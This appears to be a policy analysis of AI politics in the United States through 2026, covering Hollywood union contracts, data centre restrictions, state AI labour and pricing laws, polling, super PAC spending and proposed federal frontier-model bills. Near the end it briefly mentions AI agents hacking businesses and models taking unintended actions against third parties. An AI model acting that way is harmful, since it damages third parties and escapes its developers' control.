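| Scripts by AI | AI may not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material | AI is not a writer, and its text does not count as a script or source material | Unchanged |
| AI as a writer's tool | No separate demand in the table | Writers may use it if the studio agrees; studios can't require it and must disclose AI material they hand over | Unchanged |
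| Training AI on scripts | Banned | No ban; the union may still argue that it is illegal | Studios must notify the union if they license scripts for training; the union can ask to discuss it, including payment |

Suppose a studio has a chatbot draft a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it. Without the contract, the studio might pay her only for a rewrite. Under the contract, she counts as the first writer, according to the union's guide for members. The studio can still generate the draft, but it saves much less money.

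The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days. Studios had wanted to scan background actors, pay them for half a day and use the copies for any purpose, according to the Authors Guild's *SAG-AFTRA Agreement Establishes Important AI Safeguards*. The Guild represents writers and sympathises with the actors, so the studios might describe their offer differently. The contract requires an actor's consent to a digital copy. With limited exceptions, a studio must get that consent when it wants to use the copy and can't collect a general permission at the start, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A 7% wage increase, new AI protections and other highlights* (2023). A studio that uses the copy must pay for the days the actor would have worked in person, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Releases Summary of Agreement, Including Details on AI Protections*.

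Some actors, including Justine Bateman, complained that these rules didn't go far enough (Los Angeles Times, *AI, raises and streaming bonuses*, 2023). The union's leaders replied that "if there's no language on the page, there's nowhere to start to build" (Los Angeles Times, *SAG-AFTRA leaders defend AI protections*, 2023).

The next contract supports them. Since 2026, producers have had to show that an AI performer adds "significant additional value" if they want to use one instead of a live actor or the actor's digital copy, according to RedShark News. An arbitrator can settle disputes. Union leaders expect the requirement to limit AI performers to a few unusual cases, but that depends on how arbitrators interpret the vague phrase. Actors approved the 2026 contract with 91.4% of the vote, Screen Daily reports, compared with 78% for the 2023 contract.

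The writers gained less in 2026. *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (Ulaby, 2026) reports that they reached a deal after less than a month of talks. They put most of their effort into rescuing their health fund, and the WGA's summary of the contract estimates that the companies will pay $280 million more into it over four years. On AI training, the companies agreed to notify the writers and talk with them, which is close to the meetings that studios had offered in 2023. A union has limited bargaining power, and members who need health insurance may reasonably want to use it for that.

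The strikes are weaker evidence for boycotting or dismissing AI. The writers stopped work without rejecting AI, and their contract lets them use it. They took it seriously enough to draft specific rules about fees, credits and disclosure. They also had far more power than most critics of AI, because studios can't replace thousands of screenwriters as easily as OpenAI can replace a customer who pays $20 a month.

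AI was also one of many issues in the writers' strike, so nobody can say how long the studios would have resisted over AI alone. The union had asked for a contract worth $429 million a year and the studios had offered $86 million. The union valued the whole final contract at $233 million a year. Much of the industry lost a year of production to the two strikes. A union with less money or less public sympathy might have had to settle before it won any rules on AI.

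### Why Shapiro and Pritzker changed course

Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, a Democrat, was an early champion of data centres, and Amazon promised his state $20 billion for at least two of them. On 18 August 2026, while running for re-election, he signed an order restricting data centres, according to *In a major shift, Gov. Josh Shapiro restricts data center development* (McGoldrick, 2026). *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs order to limit new data centers* (Aton and Marshall, 2026) explains that the order will in effect stop new projects that local officials oppose, though it isn't a moratorium. By then Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois, another Democrat, had revoked data centres' tax breaks, a move that Otterbein and Thompson also call a stark reversal.

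Pressure from campaigners who demanded a complete halt may have led a cautious governor to adopt something milder, but a governor who simply followed opinion polls would have done the same. In a Gallup poll that Cohen cites, 71% of Americans opposed data centres, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents.

Shapiro blamed the developers, saying too many of them were "trying to bulldoze our community", according to CBS News' *Shapiro on placing guardrails on AI data centers in Pennsylvania* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen talked about electricity bills instead. Politicians choose reasons that sound good, so neither statement is strong evidence of motive.

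The contents of Shapiro's order are somewhat better evidence. Shapiro gave weight to the objections of local officials, whom residents' groups can lobby at council meetings. A governor worried only about electricity bills could have concentrated on who pays for power lines, which suggests that organised opposition had some influence on Shapiro.

The election probably mattered too. Shapiro's Republican opponent, Stacy Garrity, supported a pause on data centres, so Shapiro risked losing voters over what *Has NIMBYism Saved Data Centers in PA?* (Dodd, 2026) calls the state's top local concern. In Ohio the Democratic candidate for governor, Amy Acton, called for a "conditional moratorium". In Michigan the Republican Senate nominee also wanted a pause. The Republican candidates were more likely responding to the same angry voters than to left-wing magazines.

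Higher bills and nearby building sites probably caused much of that anger, and campaigners told people what to blame and what to demand. A household whose bill rises by $20 a month can blame the utility, the weather or the president, so someone has to connect the increase to a data centre and suggest what the governor should do about it. That would give activists a real but limited role, and many of them are neighbours with no connection to the left.

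The order also illustrates the other side's worry about details. Spotlight PA's *Bad actors can still skirt Shapiro's new data center rules* (2026) reports that the order makes building much harder for developers who don't meet strict standards, but that some could still get around them. Campaigners who want no data centres at all have little reason to work on closing such gaps.

### Construction unions

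The left has lost some allies in the labour movement by demanding a halt. The building trades would lose work immediately, while the benefits to nurses or teachers are less certain and would come later.

Opposition to a moratorium extends beyond the building trades. Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts labour federation told Axios that "we can build data centers responsibly" and that hospitals and universities need them. At the same convention, Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, said that technology's promise of easier work had "rung hollow". Lynch and Brown could easily support the same rule on human review while disagreeing about whether to build data centres.

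Maine's data centre bill lost its union support over the disagreement, which doesn't seem to have spread to rules on AI at work. California's labour federation won several such laws in 2026, while unions elsewhere were fighting over construction. By backing a halt, the left therefore seems to lose union support mainly on data centres.

### From Bernie to Bannon

The left gained some unlikely allies while it was losing some of its usual ones. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the risks of advanced AI, held a conference in New Orleans for people across what it called the "Bernie-to-Bannon" range. (Steve Bannon is a former strategist for President Trump.) Over two days, progressives, conservatives, religious leaders and AI safety campaigners wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration.

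Bracy, who took part, writes that the declaration combines limits on corporate power with the protection of families. The participants included parents whose children, she writes, had been hurt or killed by AI, and Bracy cried when one mother described her child's death. She also says Bannon made the most compelling argument for regulating AI that she has heard.

These partners can reach Republican legislators who would ignore a union or a civil rights group. They also care most about children, and the bills that protect children have won unanimous votes in the Senate.

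The case against them is that they may support only the parts of the left's programme that they already liked. A religious conservative may want chatbots kept away from teenagers but have no interest in a warehouse worker's right to appeal. Kak of the AI Now Institute sees this difficulty in broad coalitions. They are better at blocking a measure, such as the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, than at writing one, because their members can share an objection without agreeing on the text of a new law.

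The left's allies on AI regulation also compete with it. Bracy observes that Bannon's wing of the coalition is building its own programme, and that AI safety groups, which have more money, seem to criticise the left most harshly. Some civil rights groups may refuse to work with Bannon because of his other politics, so allying with him could lose the left their support. AI safety campaigners disagree about whether to build a mass movement or keep lobbying quietly, according to Transformer, so the left can't be sure what kind of partner they will be.

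The left can limit these risks by cooperating on one bill at a time. Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal sponsored a bill that would let people sue over AI training without consent, and neither senator had to accept the other's views on unions. A general declaration is less useful because signing it commits nobody to vote for anything, though it may help people find partners for the next bill.

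### Evidence that would settle it

Researchers could adapt the climate experiments to AI fairly cheaply. All participants would read about a group that wants human review of dismissals. Some would also read about campaigners who call AI a con, demand a moratorium or blockade a building site. A week later, researchers would ask all of them about the group and about a specific bill on human review. The delay would reduce the artificial contrast in the 2022 experiments. Detecting an effect as small as the one in those experiments would take roughly 800 people for each version of the reading.

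If reading about the blockade or the moratorium raised support for the bill, that would support the view that pressure helps. If calling AI a con lowered support for the bill, Bracy and Kagan-Kans would have the evidence they now lack. If both happened, the left should worry more about people dismissing AI than about people demanding a halt.

To separate the effect of activists from that of rising electricity bills, researchers could compare counties where bills rose by similar amounts but only some had an organised opposition group, and record when local officials changed position. Groups tend to form where a developer has already proposed something unpopular, so the test would be fairer if the counties also had similar proposals.

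The moratorium bills that many legislatures had in 2026 offer another test. If a moratorium bill makes milder rules easier to pass, some legislators who reject it should start supporting bills on energy costs or disclosure after it appears. If it mainly drives away allies, those milder bills should lose sponsors, as the Maine bill lost union support.

Influence over a bill's details is harder to measure, but its drafts show what changed. The unions that sponsored SB 947 still lost its provisions for an independent investigation and a worker's right to sue, so taking part in negotiations is not always enough. Researchers could trace which clauses survived in many such bills, and check whether they survived more often when the people negotiating them could also call a strike or threaten a legislator's seat.

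## Which proposals have become law, and why

By December 2026 several American states had passed rules on work, prices and competition that the left had asked for. Two governors had temporarily halted data centres statewide, and plans to tax or own the AI companies had not reached a vote.

| Type | Proposal | Place | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | SB 7, human review and advance notice | California | Vetoed October 2025 |
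| Work | SB 947, human review | California | Signed; starts July 2027 |
| Work | SB 951, AB 1883 and AB 1331, on layoff notices, emotion tracking and bathrooms | California | Signed |
| Work | No Robot Bosses Act | US Congress | Stalled |
| Work | Platform Work Directive | EU | Adopted 2024; four governments met the deadline |
| Work | Algorithmic management in all workplaces | EU | No Commission proposal by 1 December |
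| Work | Trades Union Congress bill | Britain | Left out of the government's employment law |
| Prices | HB 895, groceries | Maryland | In force |
| Prices | Public Act 26-130, all retailers | Connecticut | Signed; starts July 2027 |
| Prices | Fair Price Protection Act, groceries and household supplies | New Jersey | Signed; starts August 2027 |
| Prices | One Fair Price Act | New York | Passed; unsigned in mid-November |
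| Prices | AB 2564 | California | Missed the deadline for its final vote |
| Prices and pay | HB26-1210 | Colorado | Vetoed June 2026 |
| Data | AB 1542, sale of sensitive data | California | Vetoed September 2026 |
| Data | COPPA 2.0, children's data | US Congress | Passed the Senate only |
| Data centres | Moratorium Act | US Congress | Introduced only |
| Data centres | 18-month moratorium | Maine | Vetoed 2026 |
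| Data centres | Temporary halts | New York, Texas | In force by governor's order |
| Competition | AB 325, shared pricing algorithms | California | In force |
| Competition | AB 1776, monopoly by one company | California | Signed; starts January 2027 |
| Ownership | AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | US Congress | Introduced only |
| Tax | Warren's and Wyden's data centre taxes | US Congress | Published plans |

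Governors signed nine of these state bills and vetoed four. All four vetoes came from Democrats whose party controlled the legislature, so electing Democrats is not enough to get such bills signed. But the sample is small, and Gavin Newsom decided eight of the 13 bills, so any pattern may partly reflect his preferences. The table also leaves out the many bills that died in committee.

### Why governors signed or vetoed

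Two California bills, SB 7 and SB 947, allow a fairly close comparison. They had the same author and the backing of the same union federation, and Governor Newsom decided on them less than a year apart. When he vetoed SB 7, he objected to its notices about harmless tools and its limit on customer ratings, and complained that it "fails to directly address incidents of misuse", according to HR Dive. He signed SB 947, which contained neither the notices nor the limit.

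However, SB 947 also left out gig workers, whom SB 7 would have covered (Maxwell, 2026, *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'*). Nobody outside the governor's office can say which change mattered most. One reason Newsom gave for vetoing SB 7 was that forthcoming rules from the state's privacy regulator partly covered the subject (Mintz, 2025, *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act*). That reason evidently wasn't decisive, because those rules also overlap with SB 947, which he signed.

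The pricing bills give mixed support to the idea that narrow bills pass. Maryland passed a law that covers only food, while Governor Jared Polis vetoed Colorado's bill, which covered nearly everything. But Connecticut's bill applied to all retailers, as Colorado's did, according to MultiState's *State Surveillance Pricing Laws Spread as Maryland Leads the Way*, and it became law. Unlike Connecticut's, Colorado's bill also covered wages. Polis had also doubted his state's AI Act, and a different governor might have signed the bill.

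Each of the four governors' vetoes came with a complaint that the bill covered too much. These complaints may be sincere, but calling a bill too broad is also a polite way for a Democratic governor to refuse a union or a consumer group.

Cost to business seems to have influenced legislators more than it influenced Governor Newsom. Legislators had removed most of the cost from SB 951 and SB 947 before the bills reached him. The California Chamber of Commerce still opposed both, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), but Newsom signed them.

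A private right of action is similar. Legislators removed workers' right to sue from SB 947 and AB 1883 before either bill reached Newsom, so he never had to decide on it. SB 7 failed even though, as Fisher Phillips noted at the time, it left enforcement to the labour commissioner and public prosecutors. New Jersey passed a pricing law that may allow triple damages.

An organised sponsor helps a proposal, and losing one hurts it, as Maine's moratorium showed. But a sponsor isn't enough, because the Californian unions also backed SB 7, which did not become law. Visible harm helps too. People can easily picture a camera in a bathroom or a higher price for the same corn flakes, whereas most have never heard of the data brokers covered by AB 1542. Visible harm isn't enough either, since Mills vetoed a halt on data centres, which are about as visible as anything in the table.

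The remaining explanation is ambition. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and in his last signing season he wanted particular attention for his AI bills, according to CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026). He signed SB 947 the day after President Trump hosted AI executives at the White House, and mocked their voluntary safety agreement. Unions had also been pressing him. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, Chrissy Lynch of the Massachusetts federation told Axios that his recent executive order on AI was "not helpful" because it only ordered more research.

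Newsom probably wanted a law against robot bosses because of his political ambitions, but he was willing to sign SB 947 because of its amendments. His ambitions were already well known in 2025, when he vetoed SB 7, and he vetoed AB 1542 in the same month that he signed SB 947.

### When narrowing empties a bill

Narrow bills pass because legislators can keep cutting a bill until the governor will sign it. What remains in a bill matters more than whether it passes, and very little remained in AB 1331. If the aim of SB 947 was an independent investigation and a right to sue, the unions lost in both 2025 and 2026.

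Their allies still count the year as a success. Merchant (2026) concedes in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that these are some of the only such laws in the country. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center told him it was a "breakthrough moment", because employers had been free to monitor and manage workers by software with "literally no rules of the road". She added that much more remained to be done.

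A weak law can be worth having if legislators later strengthen it, as the Hollywood unions have done with parts of their contracts. But they can also use it as an excuse to drop the issue. SB 947 doesn't take effect until July 2027, so there is no evidence yet on which will happen in California.

### What the polls asked

Public support can't explain why some of these bills passed and others failed, because nearly all of them are popular. The figures that unions cite most come from David Binder Research's survey for the AFL-CIO. The firm polled 1,164 registered voters in mid-April 2026, including an oversample of 364 union members, with a margin of error of 2.9 points, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*. The survey appears to be the source of the 95% support for human decisions that WLRN broadcast. Respondents were asked about a proposal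 to "require a human to be the final decision-maker" on matters affecting individual workers and their jobs. In the same survey, 85% wanted workers to have a say in how technology for their work is designed.

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, also surveyed voters with the AFL-CIO. The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead* paraphrases the questions and gives no sample size:

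- 85% agreed that workers must know if AI is monitoring them.
- 79% said AI shouldn't be used without meaningful human oversight.
- 78% thought workers should share in the profits AI creates.
- 72% wanted workers to have a voice in how employers introduce it.

On monitoring, the Binder poll found 94%, nine points more. The difference suggests that these numbers depend a good deal on the wording and on who is asked. But even the lowest figure is a large, bipartisan majority. AFL-CIO's *New Polling* found that Democrats and Republicans differed by only three to six points on transparency, human oversight and workers' voice.

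Pollsters not working for unions find a more hesitant public. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,594 people online in March. It found that 57% thought AI was moving too fast and 2% too slowly, but 44% were optimistic about its future and 41% pessimistic. Respondents worried about losing jobs to AI but did not see it as an immediate threat.

Few people vote on the subject either, so a legislator who ignores AI will annoy many voters but lose few of them for that reason alone. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of respondents to a New York Times/Siena poll in October named AI or data centres as the most important issue in deciding their vote. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor. Both results can be right because the first poll asked people to name one issue in their own words, while the second asked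 how much this particular issue had mattered.

The poll questions are also too general to settle a dispute over drafting. A respondent who wants a person to make the final decision would get that from either the March version of SB 947 or the much weaker signed law. Lobbyists spent the summer on differences like those between the two versions, which no poll covered. Uber knows what a clause on independent contractors would cost it, but most drivers probably never heard of the clause.

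Opponents can usually stop a popular bill just by delaying it, as they did with California's AB 2564. In Washington, committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

### Campaign money and the 2026 elections

Many Democrats had a further reason to keep quiet. Party strategists advised midterm candidates not to antagonise pro-AI groups with more than $300 million to spend, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Democrats Warned Not to Upset Multi-Million Dollar AI Lobbyists* (Wilkins, 2026). Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collaborative, the think tank that tested Instacart's prices, described a "chilling effect" and said that a candidate who might attract $20 million of hostile spending will often find it "easier to say nothing".

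The industry's groups ended up spending much less than that. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs, which can spend without limit on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that favour regulation spent $44.4 million. (The $250 million figure in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) includes cryptocurrency groups.) But the threat of spending could still have kept some candidates silent, and spending records wouldn't show that.

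| Campaign groups | What they want | Main funders | Result in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One light federal law that overrides the states | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife | Lost three competitive races; won mainly safe seats |
| Public First | Binding safety rules for advanced AI | Anthropic | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
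| Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together | To make AI money toxic for candidates | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Most of the money spent in support of AI regulation did not come from the left. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. Unions, including the American Federation of Teachers, partly funded Guardrails Alliance. Unions spend far more on elections in general, but they don't label that spending by issue, so there is no total for what they spent on AI.

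The best-known contest was a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had sponsored the RAISE Act, the AI safety bill that Governor Hochul softened, and he promised to pursue the same cause in Congress. Think Big, part of the Leading the Future network, spent roughly $8 million to oppose him. Groups linked to Anthropic and one funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen spent about $18 million to support him, according to City & State (2026).

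Bores lost to Micah Lasher 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). Neither side had spent much on Lasher. Fortune (2026) reported that in his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" he wouldn't take his cues from either of them on protecting children, jobs and the environment.

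The industry could present Bores's loss to Lasher as a warning to other legislators, and $8 million of attacks may have decided such a close race. But Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by more than two to one, and the field of eight included a member of the Kennedy family. Lasher also didn't win by defending the industry. If anything, the large sums from Anthropic's side made it easier for a rival to treat Bores as one company's candidate.

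In November the industry's groups did badly. Their biggest general-election bet was on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". She lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported, according to Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that some groups had changed tactics before the vote because voters in both parties were hostile.

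The campaign for regulation doesn't deserve all the credit for this, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First supported candidates of both parties who wanted AI rules. Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost, which suggests that party mattered much more than AI. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together say they defeated all 11 of their targets, but both count Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so there were only ten. Nine of them were Republicans. The national swing against their party could explain every defeat except that of Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat.

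Campaign spending wasn't a reliable guide to candidates' views either. Alliance for a Better Future, a group that supports the AI industry, spent about $1 million on Mike Rogers's losing campaign in Michigan, although he had called for a one-year moratorium on data centres.

Local votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public wants, because people voted on the subject itself. Gage counts 41 local measures in ten states, and voters went against the industry in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. No governor could veto these results or bargain over the text. But the votes were about buildings in particular places, so they don't show that the same voters would choose a rule on automated dismissal over lower costs for employers.

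### Congress from January

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats and as many as 261 of the 435 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives, so Trump's consent would help a bill more than a few extra Democratic seats would.

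Hashim expects a strong law on the most advanced models in the first months of 2027. He argues that Republicans will feel freer to defy Trump, that AI companies will soften their opposition, and that Trump might sign a law he would once have rejected. This is plausible for safety, because the summer's incidents alarmed both parties, but less plausible for the rest of the left's programme. Taxes on data centres could avoid the filibuster, since budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority, but Trump could still veto them.

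Democrats also have to agree among themselves. Irwin, Hashim and Ford point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (2026) that the party won with many kinds of candidate and little consensus on AI. Some may also become less willing to regulate AI once they share responsibility for the economy, since governing parties tend to talk more about promoting AI than opposition parties do.

Three proposals on advanced models were under discussion in early December. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

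| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, a draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Government safety standards; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
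| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The last row matters most to unions and privacy campaigners. Unlike the summer's House drafts, the three current proposals would not override stronger state laws, so California could keep SB 947 and Maryland could keep its grocery law. Unions and their allies asked for this "floor, not a ceiling" in the April letter that the Economic Policy Institute published.

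The letter also asked Congress to put workers at the centre of any federal law, but the proposals do much less to meet that request. The comparison by Hashim and his colleagues mentions no rule on dismissal, workplace monitoring, pay, surveillance pricing or the sale of personal data. The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator require "meaningful human oversight", a phrase that unions also use, but in the Act it refers to people supervising AI research inside the companies. The draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. This could help a business hacked by an AI agent, but probably not a packer dismissed by her employer's software, because the software would be doing what it was intended to do.

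The coalition behind these proposals has different priorities from the unions. In September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, and asked them not to override stronger state laws. They described these as the minimum, and said whistleblowers and children's chatbots also deserved attention. Their letter didn't mention dismissals or pay. Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute signed both this letter and the unions' letter in April, so they don't oppose protection for workers, but they evidently don't treat it as part of the same bill.

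A sponsor could add a section on work or data when reintroducing one of these proposals in January. That might attract union support but lose the four Republican votes, since business groups that care little about frontier models would then have a reason to fight the bill. A separate bill on automated dismissal would avoid that risk, but it would have to compete for time in the Senate. In September, senators expected none of their AI bills to move, including a ban on superintelligence that Sanders wanted (Stanciuc 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

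AI companies are also proposing their own bills. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged a leaked Anthropic draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and feared that passing it would prevent stronger legislation.

Preemption could return as a condition of a deal. Trump has spent a year trying to stop states from regulating AI, and he or a Republican senator whose vote the Democrats need could demand that a federal safety law override state rules. Safety groups might accept an override limited to the developers of advanced models, and it would do the unions little harm. An override that also covered employers and shops would put at risk almost everything the left has won on AI in the states.
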